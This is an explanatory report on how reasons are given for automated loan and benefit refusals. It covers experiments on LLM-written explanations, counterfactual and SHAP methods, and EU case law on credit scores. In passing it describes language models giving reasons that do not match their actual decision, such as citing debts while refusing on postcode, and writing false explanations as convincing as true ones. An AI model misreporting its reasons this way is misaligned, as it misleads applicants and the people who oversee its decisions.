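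Refusals with several reasons made up 3,246 of the 3,428 possible refusals of student aid. This doesn't show how common they are among real applicants, because the count gives every combination of facts equal weight, however unlikely. When the researcher held fixed the facts that people can't change, such as citizenship, no change to the other facts could reverse 45 per cent of the food assistance refusals with several reasons and 86 per cent of the housing ones.

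### How often models' explanations give recourse

Twenty models then wrote 141,750 explanations for up to 420 of these refusals. Each prompt included the request and the decision, and most also included the rules. The standard prompt asked for two to four sentences. Another model listed the facts each explanation gave as reasons, and software calculated whether any change to those facts could reverse the refusal. The researcher read 200 of the explanations and reached the same result for 95 per cent of them.

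With the standard prompt, five leading commercial models gave recourse in 92 to 99 per cent of refusals with several reasons, mostly at low reasoning effort. Four medium-sized open models ranged from 44 to 97 per cent and eleven small ones from 23 to 70 per cent. Switching reasoning on raised four of the open models from between 40 and 77 per cent to between 89 and 99 per cent. All groups did worse as the number of reasons grew:

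| Sufficient reasons | Small open models | Open models with reasoning on | Leading commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 59% | 97% | 99% |
| Three | 33% | 92% | 98% |
| Four or more | 12% | 76% | 84% |

An organisation that checked only whether its explanations were correct would miss these failures. The researcher tested how well naming a rule that caused the refusal predicted recourse, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score was 0.93 for the small open models' explanations of refusals with one reason, but 0.49 across all 20 models for refusals with several reasons. Of 17,859 explanations that stated at least one sufficient reason in full, 37 per cent would have left the person refused.

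Using a language model as the checker helped only when it was asked the right question. When three models were asked whether the reasons were correct, they rated 84 to 89 per cent of explanations at least 4 out of 5, and their ratings scored between 0.56 and 0.62 at predicting recourse. When the models were asked whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97, but Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67.

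The recourse figures are optimistic, because an explanation passes if some change to the facts it cites would change the decision, even if the explanation doesn't suggest that change. When the prompt told three small models to say exactly what the person should change, 25 to 34 per cent of their explanations passed, but the advice worked as written in only 17 to 21 per cent of cases. This prompt did not do meaningfully better than the standard one.

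Fixed rules made all these decisions, and the models only explained them. When a language model makes the decision itself, no rulebook lists which reasons were sufficient, and different tests can rank the same facts differently. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) had eight models choose financial advisers for invented clients and name the three facts that mattered most. They measured how often changing a fact changed the choice, and how often the choice stayed the same when that fact was kept and the others were hidden. The two rankings of the named facts agreed only weakly, with average correlations of 0.18 to 0.35. Two people could therefore rank the same model's reasons differently and both be right, if one wanted to know what would change the decision and the other what was enough to produce it.

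### The case for counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, made the best-known case for telling people what would have changed a decision. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and explains that it would have approved the loan if they had earned £45,000. They argue that an explanation should help a person understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. The bank's explanation does all three to some extent. The applicant learns that income mattered, can object if the bank has the wrong figure, and knows what income to aim for.

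None of this requires the bank to describe how its model works. Wachter and colleagues think such a description might expose trade secrets and would mean little to most people, since a modern model can have millions of interacting parts.

A correct counterfactual explanation also avoids the fault in the housing letter. It must describe a change that would reverse the decision, so for that family it would have to mention both the assets and the home.

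Wachter and colleagues' ideal explanation gives the smallest change that would reverse the decision, but which change is smallest depends on how one measures it. They trained a small model to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. For one Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, the model predicted a below-average result. Under one measure of distance, the smallest change that produced an average prediction was raising the grade average to 5.3, which is above the top of the usual scale, and the exam score to 28.9. Under another, it was raising the exam score to 33.5 and keeping the same grades. Both changes also required the student to be white, which showed that the predictions depended on race.

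"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" doesn't say which measure is right, and recommends giving people several different counterfactuals. It also acknowledges that counterfactuals don't provide the statistics needed to test a system for racial bias, and may not be enough when someone needs to know how the system works.

### From facts in a file to things a person can do

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that what a person does to change one fact in their file may change other facts too. Suppose a lender considers both income and length of employment, and tells an applicant to earn $5,000 more. If the applicant moves to a better-paid job, their length of employment goes back to zero, and the lender may refuse them again. If they wait for a pay rise, their length of employment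 grows too, so a smaller rise might be enough. The housing family has a similar problem, because the money from selling its home could push its assets above the limit.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that a counterfactual describes what would have to be different for a person to get another decision, but not how to bring that about. They propose using a causal model to recommend actions instead. Wachter and colleagues had deliberately avoided relying on causal models because accurate ones are hard to build.

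Changing a feature in the direction an explanation suggests may not help either. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example of a model that refuses someone with three loans. It would approve the same person with two loans or none, but not with one. An applicant told to reduce their number of loans might repay two and be refused again.

Barocas and colleagues also question the idea of a smallest change. Depending on the lender's data, a year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income or to $10,000. Neither figure measures how hard the change would be for a particular applicant, who may be ill or caring for a parent. The lender could find out by collecting more personal information, but respecting applicants' autonomy in this way would invade their privacy.

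Their most serious objection for a refused applicant is that the easiest fact to change may not be the one that counted most. A decision might depend largely on race, yet a somewhat higher income might also have reversed it. A counterfactual explanation that mentions only income is true, but it hides the discrimination and suggests that the applicant controlled the outcome. A list of the main reasons should show what counted most against the applicant, even if they can't change it. Barocas and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of explanation serve different purposes and organisations rarely discuss which one they are choosing.

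Conversely, a list of main reasons can omit facts that could have changed the decision. Cheon and colleagues studied the common practice of scoring how much each fact contributed to a refusal and listing the highest-scoring facts in the letter. For one refused borrower, each of the four listed facts was either impossible to change, such as age, or would not have reversed the refusal if changed alone. Changing either of two unlisted facts, monthly income and having multiple credit lines, could have reversed it.

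### Who chooses the explanation

In practice, the organisation that made the decision chooses which true explanation to give. Barocas and colleagues warn that it can choose in its own interest. For example, a lender might tell an applicant how to qualify for a loan at the most profitable interest rate, but not how to qualify for a lower rate.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, imagine a lender, Bob, who rejects an applicant, Alice. Bob tells her that a higher income and two more years of work would have got her the loan. That is true, and when Alice reapplies two years later with a higher salary, she is approved. But she would also have been approved the first time if she had been a man. Bob claims to prefer explanations that change the fewest facts, and by that standard he should have given her the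 one about gender. Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking as giving an explanation that isn't the best one by the provider's real criterion.

Researchers found it hard to detect when a provider picks the explanation that suits it. In one test, the provider claimed to choose the explanation with the fewest changes but secretly avoided any that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor who knew the stated procedure and checked the first 10 cases would have found nothing wrong. In 8 of the first 100, another explanation had fewer changes. A provider can also look at the possible explanations first and then announce a criterion that favours the one it wants.

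Chance makes detection even harder. Many programs that search for counterfactuals start from random values and stop at the first one that works. Hinns and colleagues ran such a program with and without the ban on sensitive facts. In 25 of 100 matched comparisons, the version with the ban made fewer changes on average, so an auditor couldn't rely on the number of changes to detect the ban. A language model's explanations also vary at random, so a bank could keep generating letters until it liked one and pass off its choice as chance.

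A better search program wouldn't remove the need to choose among explanations. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) shows that ten programs gave very different counterfactuals for the same case. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists properties one might want in such a program and proves that no program can have them all. Barocas and colleagues would at least require organisations to disclose how they choose their explanations. They expect firms to resist letting applicants choose from many counterfactuals, which would give the organisation less discretion but could reveal enough to reconstruct the model.

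### What this means for letters that vary

The 20 letters in the original loan example split 9, 7 and 4 between debts, credit history and irregular income. If each ground was enough for a refusal, all 20 letters can be true, but a letter that names only one ground gives no recourse. If the refusal depended on all three grounds together, the letters can again all be true, and each one gives recourse, because improving any one ground would reverse the decision. The bank can tell these cases apart by running the model on versions of the file with different grounds improved:

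| Improved in the file | If each ground was enough | If all three were needed |
|---|---|---|
| One ground | Refused | Approved |
| Two grounds | Refused | Approved |
| All three grounds | Approved | Approved |

There are eight versions, including the original, and the bank should run each several times. Other patterns are possible, such as any two grounds being enough for a refusal. But if improving the income never changes the decision, whatever the state of the debts and credit history, the four letters that blame irregular income are wrong about the cause, even though the applicant's income may well be irregular.

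If each ground was enough on its own, there may also be no main reason to give in a letter. The most frequent reason isn't necessarily the most important one. In a side experiment, *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* tested models on invented rules for blocking an AI agent's actions. When several reasons applied, three small models agreed on the same one in 73 to 82 per cent of cases, compared with about 40 per cent expected by chance. They tended to pick a striking reason, such as an attempt to send data to an unknown website. Similarly, the nine letters about debts may show only that debts are an obvious thing to mention.

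If the letters differ because the model picks from several true reasons, the bank has to decide which of those reasons every letter must include. Making the letters identical would not be enough, since 20 identical letters about debts would still leave out the credit history. If the letters contain invented reasons, the bank has to find and remove them. It needs to check for both problems, because asking the model for every reason can fill in what a letter leaves out but may also add reasons that had nothing to do with the refusal.

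## Are explanations calculated from outside the model more stable?

A bank that distrusts its model's own account of a refusal can instead calculate which facts in the file counted against the applicant. It changes the file in many ways, records how the model's output changes, and assigns each fact a share of the result. Such calculations are called attribution methods. The best known is SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly between players. The shares SHAP assigns can change from one calculation to the next, even when the model is an ordinary credit-scoring program with no randomness in its predictions.

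### How SHAP divides up a refusal

Suppose a credit model uses only two facts, an applicant's debts and the length of their credit history. It estimates a 90 per cent risk of default for an applicant with heavy debts and a short history, and a 10 per cent risk for a reference applicant with modest debts and a long history. SHAP divides the 80-point difference between the two facts.

It starts from the reference applicant and swaps in the real applicant's facts one at a time. With heavy debts alone, the model puts the risk at 50 per cent, and with a short history alone, at 30 per cent. Each fact's contribution depends on which one goes in first, so SHAP averages over both orders:

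| Order | Debts | Credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Debts first | 50 − 10 = 40 | 90 − 50 = 40 |
| Credit history first | 90 − 30 = 60 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Average | 50 | 30 |

With more facts, the share of fact i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

d is the number of facts, and the sum runs over every group S of facts other than i. v(S) is the model's output when the facts in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the facts in S come before fact i.

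*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) sets out what this rule guarantees: the shares add up to the whole difference, two facts with the same effect in every combination get equal shares, and a fact that never has an effect gets nothing.

The number of combinations doubles with each extra fact, so a model that uses 16 facts has 65,536. SHAP also usually compares the applicant with many people from the training data, not one reference applicant. Running the model on every combination for every person would take too long, so the software typically uses a random sample of those people, and often of the combinations too.

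The choice of reference applicant can change which reason comes first. Suppose the reference applicant has fairly heavy debts and a 40 per cent risk. Substituting only the real applicant's debts would raise that risk to 50 per cent, while substituting only the short credit history would raise it to 80 per cent. Debts now get 10 points and credit history 40. Both sets of shares are correct, but they compare the applicant with different people.

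### Two calculations with no reason in common

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They used two credit datasets, one on income and one on diabetes, with five kinds of model, including decision trees and neural networks. In the main tests, they ran each SHAP calculation five times, comparing each person with 100 people from the training data.

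A neural network gave one applicant in the German Credit dataset a 94 per cent probability of being a bad risk. One of five calculations explaining this prediction listed the size of the loan, existing credits and the length of the loan as the top three factors. Another, for the same model and file, listed savings, the applicant's current account and credit history. Across the five calculations, credit history ranked from third to eleventh.

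This applicant was an extreme case. For the median applicant in the same dataset, three factors each appeared in the top three in at least four of the five calculations. The leading factor was also much steadier on the small datasets than on Give Me Some Credit, which has 45,000 borrowers. With the same type of neural network, these were the shares of pairs of calculations that differed:

| Dataset | Different top three | Different leading factor |
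|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 28% | 4% |
| Diabetes | 30% | 6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 49% | 43% |

Slight errors were probably enough to reorder the factors because several had small and similar shares. This would also explain why a confident prediction didn't guarantee stable reasons. Explanations were generally less stable when the predicted probability was near 50 per cent. But on Give Me Some Credit, explanations for several types of model were at least as unstable when the probability was above 90 or below 10 per cent.

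Hwang and colleagues also separated two sources of randomness by changing the random number generator's starting value, or seed, either for training the model or for calculating the explanation. Retraining the model generally changed the explanation more on the two smaller datasets, while recalculating the explanation changed it more on the two larger ones. The separation is imperfect because the explanation seed didn't control all the randomness inside SHAP.

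More computing can remove much of the sampling error. On Give Me Some Credit, comparing each borrower with 1,600 people instead of 100 cut the share of pairs with different top-three lists from 49 to 19 per cent. On the diabetes data, using everyone in the training set reduced disagreement to almost zero. The 100-person calculation on Give Me Some Credit took about 24 hours for 9,000 borrowers, or roughly ten seconds each. If the time grows in proportion, using 1,600 people would take under three minutes per borrower, and a bank could surely spend that long before refusing someone a loan.

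Software can produce stable lists with less computation by grouping the training data and comparing the applicant with a typical profile from each group, instead of with people picked at random. Repeated calculations then nearly agree, but the lists can be less accurate. For a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three differed from the top three based on the full training set in 89 per cent of comparisons, against 6 per cent with random picks. Similarly, fixing the seed repeats one estimate without making it more accurate.

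### Equally good models with different reasons

Even a perfectly calculated explanation describes only one model, and a bank could often have trained another that predicts just as well. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022) made this point in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, before the work on repeated calculations. They trained 1,224 models on each of three datasets and kept the best 36, which could differ in design. They also trained the best design 100 times, changing only the random seed. They used the same samples in every SHAP calculation when comparing models, so any disagreement between explanations came from the models.

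They counted how often the top three factors for the same person differed between two models. They also counted contradictions, where a factor in either model's top five raised the person's risk in one model and lowered it in the other.

| Dataset | Different top three, seed only | Different top three, best 36 | Contradiction, seed only | Contradiction, best 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card payments | 51% | 79% | 9% | 55% |
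| Give Me Some Credit | 36% | 60% | 10% | 29% |
| Car insurance claims | 43% | 77% | 1% | 24% |

Agreement on the prediction was a poor guide to agreement on the reasons. On two of the datasets, the two were almost unrelated.

Each of these explanations can be true of its own model, so the differences between them are not errors in the way that sampling differences are. But they do make advice to applicants less durable. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers on equally good models, notes that a change which reverses one model's decision often fails to reverse another's. An applicant may spend a year following the bank's advice and then be assessed by a new model.

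Better software can't remove this problem when facts are closely correlated, as income and the debt ratio usually are. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that no ranking of correlated facts can be at once faithful to each model, stable when the bank retrains, and complete, meaning it always puts one fact above the other. If income matters more in one good model and the debt ratio matters more in another, a ranking that stays the same when the bank switches between them is wrong about one of them. The only alternative is to call the two facts tied, which makes the ranking incomplete.

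One recommendation is to average the shares over at least 25 models, which keeps reversals below 1 per cent but produces ties. The drawback for a refused applicant is that the average describes 25 models, only one of which made the decision. It would explain the refusal properly only if the bank also let all 25 decide.

### Applying the calculation to a language model

A language model adds its own randomness. SHAP assumes that the same input always gives the same output, and Naudot and colleagues show that the shares may not add up to the total if it doesn't. In the two-fact example, the calculation of each fact's share uses the figure for heavy debts alone. If the model gives 50 per cent the first time and 60 per cent the second, the shares come to 50 and 25, five points short of the total. Naudot and colleagues solve this by storing each answer and reusing it. The shares then add up, but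 each stored answer is still one random draw, so a fresh calculation could produce different shares.

The other difficulty is the amount of computation required. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) had three small language models estimate the chance that borrowers on the LendingClub platform would repay, using 21 facts about each loan. They applied SHAP to 250 loans, which took about 440 runs of the model per loan even with only five reference profiles and four random orders. Trying every combination against the same five profiles would have taken more than ten million runs per loan.

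AlMarri and colleagues also asked each model, in a separate prompt, whether each fact would help or harm an application. All three models answered that a higher debt-to-income ratio would harm it. The SHAP results matched this for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, but for Gemma 2 9B they indicated that high ratios raised the predicted chance of repayment. AlMarri and colleagues conclude that self-explanations often fail to match the calculated shares. Their detailed evidence for this is limited, because they discuss only two facts closely, and for the second, LendingClub's own credit grade, the models' answers matched SHAP. The models were also describing each fact's general effect rather than explaining a particular decision. The mismatch for Gemma could also partly reflect an error in the SHAP calculation, which was very rough and which AlMarri and colleagues don't report repeating.

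A conventional credit model ranked borrowers by risk better than any of the language models. It scored 0.73, while the best language model scored 0.67 and guessing would score 0.5. For a file of 21 standard facts, the bank might do better to use the conventional model, which also takes far less work to explain.

*Shapley in Context* (2026) takes a more favourable view of these calculations for language models that assess financial text. It argues that shares measured against a fixed baseline follow principles that financial experts would expect, though it also lists the amount of computation required as a limitation. A fixed baseline removes the random choice of reference people, but not any randomness in the model.

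Larger language models may give steadier attributions when the text changes slightly. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* uses a simpler method than SHAP. It deletes one word at a time and measures how much the model's confidence in its answer falls. The researchers altered the texts with typing errors, deleted or reordered words, synonyms and machine translation, then checked whether the most important word had changed. It changed in 47 per cent of cases for two older, much smaller classifiers, 15 per cent for language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and 8 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B. The older classifiers almost always kept their answer, so the most important word changed far more often than the answer did.

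The texts were film reviews and news stories, and the researchers didn't rerun unchanged texts to see how much the attributions varied without any edits. Some changes in the attributions were also legitimate, because if an edit removes the most important word, another has to take its place.

### Measures of faithfulness that disagree

If two calculations give different reasons, a bank could test which reasons are more faithful and send those, but the result can depend on the test. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves this with a constructed model that uses four facts and gives the applicant a score of 20. Three explanations each assign shares to the four facts and name the two with the largest shares. The researchers rate the explanations on three accepted measures of faithfulness.

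Sufficiency measures how much the score falls when only the named facts are kept and the others are reset to a baseline. A smaller fall means a better explanation. Comprehensiveness measures the fall when the named facts are reset and the others are kept, so a larger fall is better. Infidelity measures how far each fact's share is from the fall in the score when that fact alone is reset, and a smaller error is better.

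| Facts named | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 19 | 14 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 13 | 15 | 25.5 |
| 3 and 4 | 14 | 19 | 28 |

A different explanation scores best on each measure. The one with zero error on infidelity scores worst on the other two. The figures are all correct and the example involves no sampling, so more computation wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

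The researchers argue that "faithful" means accurate, and that an explanation can't be accurate until someone decides what it means. The explanation "Facts 3 and 4" could mean that the score depends on those facts or that they are enough to produce it. Anyone choosing a measure therefore has to justify it by how the explanation will be used.

### How one bank's researchers choose the reasons

The same work applies this argument to a method that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in refusal notices. The bank later filed a patent application for it. The method groups related facts into factors that a notice can name, such as credit history, then uses a version of SHAP with a single approved applicant as the reference. The notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

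This method requires choosing an approved applicant for the comparison. The Wells Fargo researchers' example uses a strong applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every fact, but their method also allows one at the borderline of approval. A borderline applicant is easier to justify, because a notice should tell people why they fell short of approval, and a comparison with an excellent applicant may give most weight to a factor on which they had already done well enough. An official US interpretation of the notice rules also lists comparison with applicants at or just above the pass mark as one acceptable method.

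It is harder to decide how an explanation should treat facts that act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when both are present. Missed payments independently add 3 points, and recent credit applications independently add 2.5. SHAP splits the 4 points equally between the short history and the heavy credit use, so a notice that gives the top two reasons names the missed payments and the recent applications. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the figure for credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

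Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. If the 4 points applied when either fact was present, correcting just one would change nothing, so both would score zero. SHAP would again give them 2 points each. Someone planning to reapply needs to know whether to fix one problem or both, but the SHAP shares are the same in either case.

### Calculating shares for the loan letters

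The bank with 20 differing letters is fairly well placed to use SHAP. There are only three grounds, so the eight versions of the file that the bank should test anyway are all the combinations SHAP requires. If the bank takes the improved values from one borderline applicant, it doesn't have to sample people or combinations, and the only randomness left is the language model's own. For the model's output, the bank can use the proportion of refusals over many runs, or the probability of the word "refuse" if its provider supplies it.

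The resulting shares would be based on how the model behaved, unlike the letters, but they would still depend on which reference applicant the bank chose and how it grouped the facts. The bank should also keep the eight results, because the three shares alone do not show which changes would have led to approval. If it uses a language model to turn the shares into a letter, it has to check the letter against them.

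## What must an explanation contain under European law?

The bank could now have 20 letters, eight test results and a set of SHAP shares, all about one refusal. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) largely determines what the bank has to tell the applicant, and the AI Act and a new directive on consumer credit add further requirements. The most useful guidance comes from court cases about credit scores, because some of the people who sued had received information that did not match the decision.

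### Decisions without a human

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Recital 71, in the regulation's preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

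The binding text is Article 15(1)(h), which lets a person ask the controller, the organisation responsible for the processing, for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision and about its consequences for them. Article 22 does not mention an explanation. Recital 71 does, but recitals only help courts interpret a law and don't create rights by themselves.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If the bank's model refuses the loan and software sends the letter, the decision is solely automated. A loan officer's signature doesn't necessarily change that. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, the human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, so an officer who routinely approves every refusal does not count. If the officer actually weighs the model's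 advice, the decision falls outside Article 22, and the applicant may have no right to an explanation under the GDPR.

Often one organisation calculates a score and another uses it. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, supplies scores to banks, phone companies and landlords. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) describes how banks used to refer refused applicants to SCHUFA, which replied that it only supplied a probability and that the bank had made the decision.

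The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on this in December 2023, in a case that, according to the accounting firm PwC, was referred by an administrative court in Wiesbaden. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. SCHUFA can then owe the explanation even though the bank wrote the refusal. The same reasoning would probably apply to a firm that runs a language model for several banks and sends them recommendations, if the banks nearly always follow them.

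### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading judgment on what an explanation must contain is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet Austria told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

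In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled in a final judgment that this was not enough. The company gave CK nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, concluded that the company had met its obligation. CK sued again, and the court in Vienna, which now had to work out exactly what the company had to tell her, appointed an expert.

The expert said that CK should receive at least the data about her that was used, the mathematical formula, the value the company assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data get the same value. To let her check this, the company should also list the scores that the same rule produced in the six months before and after hers.

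The CJEU instead held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. It arrived at this phrase partly by comparing translations of the GDPR, which are all equally authoritative. Where the English text has "logic", the Czech has a word for procedure and the Polish a word for principles. The word used for "meaningful" is closer to "useful" in the Dutch text and to "relevant" in the Romanian. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so an explanation has to be both relevant and easy to understand.

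Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is therefore enough, because neither gives the person a concise and intelligible explanation. But a company can't refuse to explain anything because its system is complex. The person must at least be able to understand which of their data the company used. The court's main argument was that people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. It agreed with its adviser's opinion, *Opinion of Advocate General Richard de la Tour* (2024), that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of both how the mechanism works and the result. A bank that sends every refused applicant the same general description of its language model would explain at most how the mechanism works, not the result.

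The court also suggested that telling CK to what extent different data would have led to a different result could be enough to comply, though the Vienna court remained free to ask for more. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, and it's convenient for a bank whose model has no formula that anyone could summarise.

To tell an applicant what would have changed the decision, the bank would have to run its model on altered versions of the applicant's file, because models are poor at predicting what would change their own decisions. It would also have to alter several facts together. Otherwise it could truthfully write that neither fewer debts nor a longer credit history would have changed the result, without telling the applicant that both together might have.

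### When the information does not match the decision

The passages most relevant to inconsistent explanations concern a contradiction between the information CK received and the assessment behind the refusal. The information from Dun & Bradstreet, including a score, showed her credit standing as very good, but the assessment had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the company's information was incorrect. It feared that the right of access would be worthless if companies could give people incorrect information.

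The CJEU answered that the remedy depends on what went wrong. If the company had simply failed to show CK the profile it made for the phone operator, she could demand that profile, because a profile that a company generates about someone is that person's personal data. But the company might also have produced two different results, an unfavourable one from the "actual" profiling and a favourable one that it obtained by equal weighting and sent to CK. It would then have to explain the difference as part of the meaningful information it owes her, and set out how it reached the actual result.

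So an accurate description of a calculation is not enough if that calculation didn't lead to the decision. Dun & Bradstreet may really have calculated a good score for CK by weighting her data equally. If so, its explanation was accurate but described the wrong score. A bank would risk the same mistake if it answered a complaint by asking a newer version of its model to explain an old refusal.

Reasons from the run that made the decision more plausibly describe what the bank "actually applied". But they also fail that test if the refusal depended on something else, no matter how often the model would repeat them.

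The judgment doesn't settle what should happen with the 20 loan letters. CK had two contradictory results, whereas the bank's letters are all refusals and differ only in their grounds. An applicant who obtained two of the letters could argue by analogy that the bank has to explain the difference. This argument seems good if each letter names a different main reason and the bank asked its model for the decision before asking for the reasons, because the letters then give conflicting accounts of the same calculation. It is weaker if the letters only list different grounds that all counted against the applicant.

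CK did not get everything she needed to check the company's explanation herself. The Vienna court had asked whether the information she receives must be enough for her to tell if the decision was really based on it. Under the answer it received, the company must explain what it actually did but need not provide the expert's list of comparison scores. Another part of Article 15 lets CK check that the data about her are correct. To find out whether an explanation is true, a person may have to rely on a court or on the data protection authority, which can demand any information it needs from the company. This limitation matters for language models because they can write false explanations that are as convincing as true ones.

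A dispute over an explanation can also outlast the model. More than five years passed between the final Austrian judgment in CK's favour and the EU Court of Justice's ruling. No model on Ku and Siddiqui's list of retired models lasted that long, so by the end of a similar dispute about a language model, the bank would probably have only its stored records and test results.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it didn't have to tell CK more because its method was a trade secret. Austrian law supported this argument because it generally ruled out access to personal data where access would reveal such a secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow this general exclusion. A company that wants to protect a secret has to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. Trade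 secrets can justify withholding some of the information, but not all of it.

This procedure suits a credit bureau that owns a formula. A bank that rents a language model may not have the secret, because the provider keeps the weights, and a judge who received the weights couldn't tell from them why the bank refused a loan. The bank does have the prompt, the lending policy and the results of test runs, which would be more useful to the judge.

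### The German SCHUFA judgments of October 2026

Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied these rules to SCHUFA in four cases on 21 October 2026 (I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25). *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports on the written judgments, whose legal reasoning is almost identical.

SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to meet their obligations by comparing them with groups who had similar data in the past. It sorts the data into types, such as earlier payment defaults, recent credit applications and length of credit history. In 2023 each of the four claimants received a letter listing the scores that SCHUFA had sent to its customers over the previous 12 months. The tables in these letters also rated the risk for each type of data, but the claimants wanted to know how the method worked (Schebitz 2026, *SCHUFA-Auskunft*).

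Pfitzer (2026) recounts in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* that SCHUFA answered several requests from the same bank about one man. It put the probability that he would meet his obligations at 2.13 per cent in one answer and 22.43 per cent in another. SCHUFA wrote to the man without explaining the difference.

Scores can vary for good reasons. According to the regional court's judgment in LG Bayreuth (2025), SCHUFA adjusts them for the customer's industry and the type of transaction. The industry can hardly explain a tenfold difference between scores given to the same bank, but a different type of loan or new data might. The man could not tell which of these caused the difference, or whether one of the figures was a mistake.

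The appeal court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to disclose, among other things, how it weighted the data. On SCHUFA's appeals, the Federal Court of Justice set aside the parts of the Dresden rulings that went against the company and sent the cases back. According to Rijo, however, the court's reasoning still requires SCHUFA to explain its weighting to people when a score was decisive for a contract, including the rating it gave to each type of data and the relative importance of those ratings.

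SCHUFA also can't refuse merely by calling its method a business secret. Earlier case law had treated the weighting as a business secret, and LG Bayreuth cites a 2014 judgment of the same federal court as authority.

The Dresden court must now examine whether each score was decisive. Claimants could have found this almost impossible to prove, since they can't see how the bank makes its decisions, and the federal judges criticised six appeal courts for demanding too much of them. Hubrig explains that if SCHUFA sends a score and a refusal follows shortly afterwards, courts should now presume that the score led to the refusal unless there is evidence otherwise. But people who have not yet suffered any disadvantage can't demand the weighting. Hubrig considers this a serious mistake, because citizens can't examine the system until it has harmed them. The objection is strong as regards public oversight,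 though an applicant with a refusal letter already meets the condition of having suffered a disadvantage.

The judges also doubted whether the right to an explanation covers SCHUFA's "base score" at all. SCHUFA calculates this score only for consumers who ask about themselves, and it can differ considerably from the scores banks see. In OLG Nürnberg (2025), SCHUFA had told banks in July 2022 that a man's probability of meeting his obligations was 1.93 or 3.92 per cent, while his base score the following April was 9.91 per cent. Because the dates differ, some of the gap may come from new data.

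The doubt makes sense if the right belongs to people who are subject to a decision, because no bank uses the base score to decide anything. It also fits the European judgment, under which CK was entitled to an account of the score behind the refusal. Like the base score, explanations that a bank has its model write specially for the applicant play no part in the decision, though they may be easier to read than anything in the bank's own records.

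A bank that uses a language model would find it harder than SCHUFA does to meet the duty to explain how it weighted each factor. SCHUFA's formula contains its ratings and weights, while the bank would have to estimate them, for instance with SHAP, and state which reference applicant it used.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person can ask an organisation to explain a decision it based on the output of a high-risk AI system, even if the decision wasn't solely automated because an employee had the final say. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's high-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and deciding who qualifies for public benefits.

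The organisation that used the system has to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role the system played in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This could require two different accounts. Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan because of the applicant's postcode but cites the applicant's debts. A loan officer reads the recommendation, agrees that the debts are too high and refuses the loan. The debts are then a real reason for the officer's decision but not for the model's recommendation. An explanation that gave only the officer's reason would leave out the system's role.

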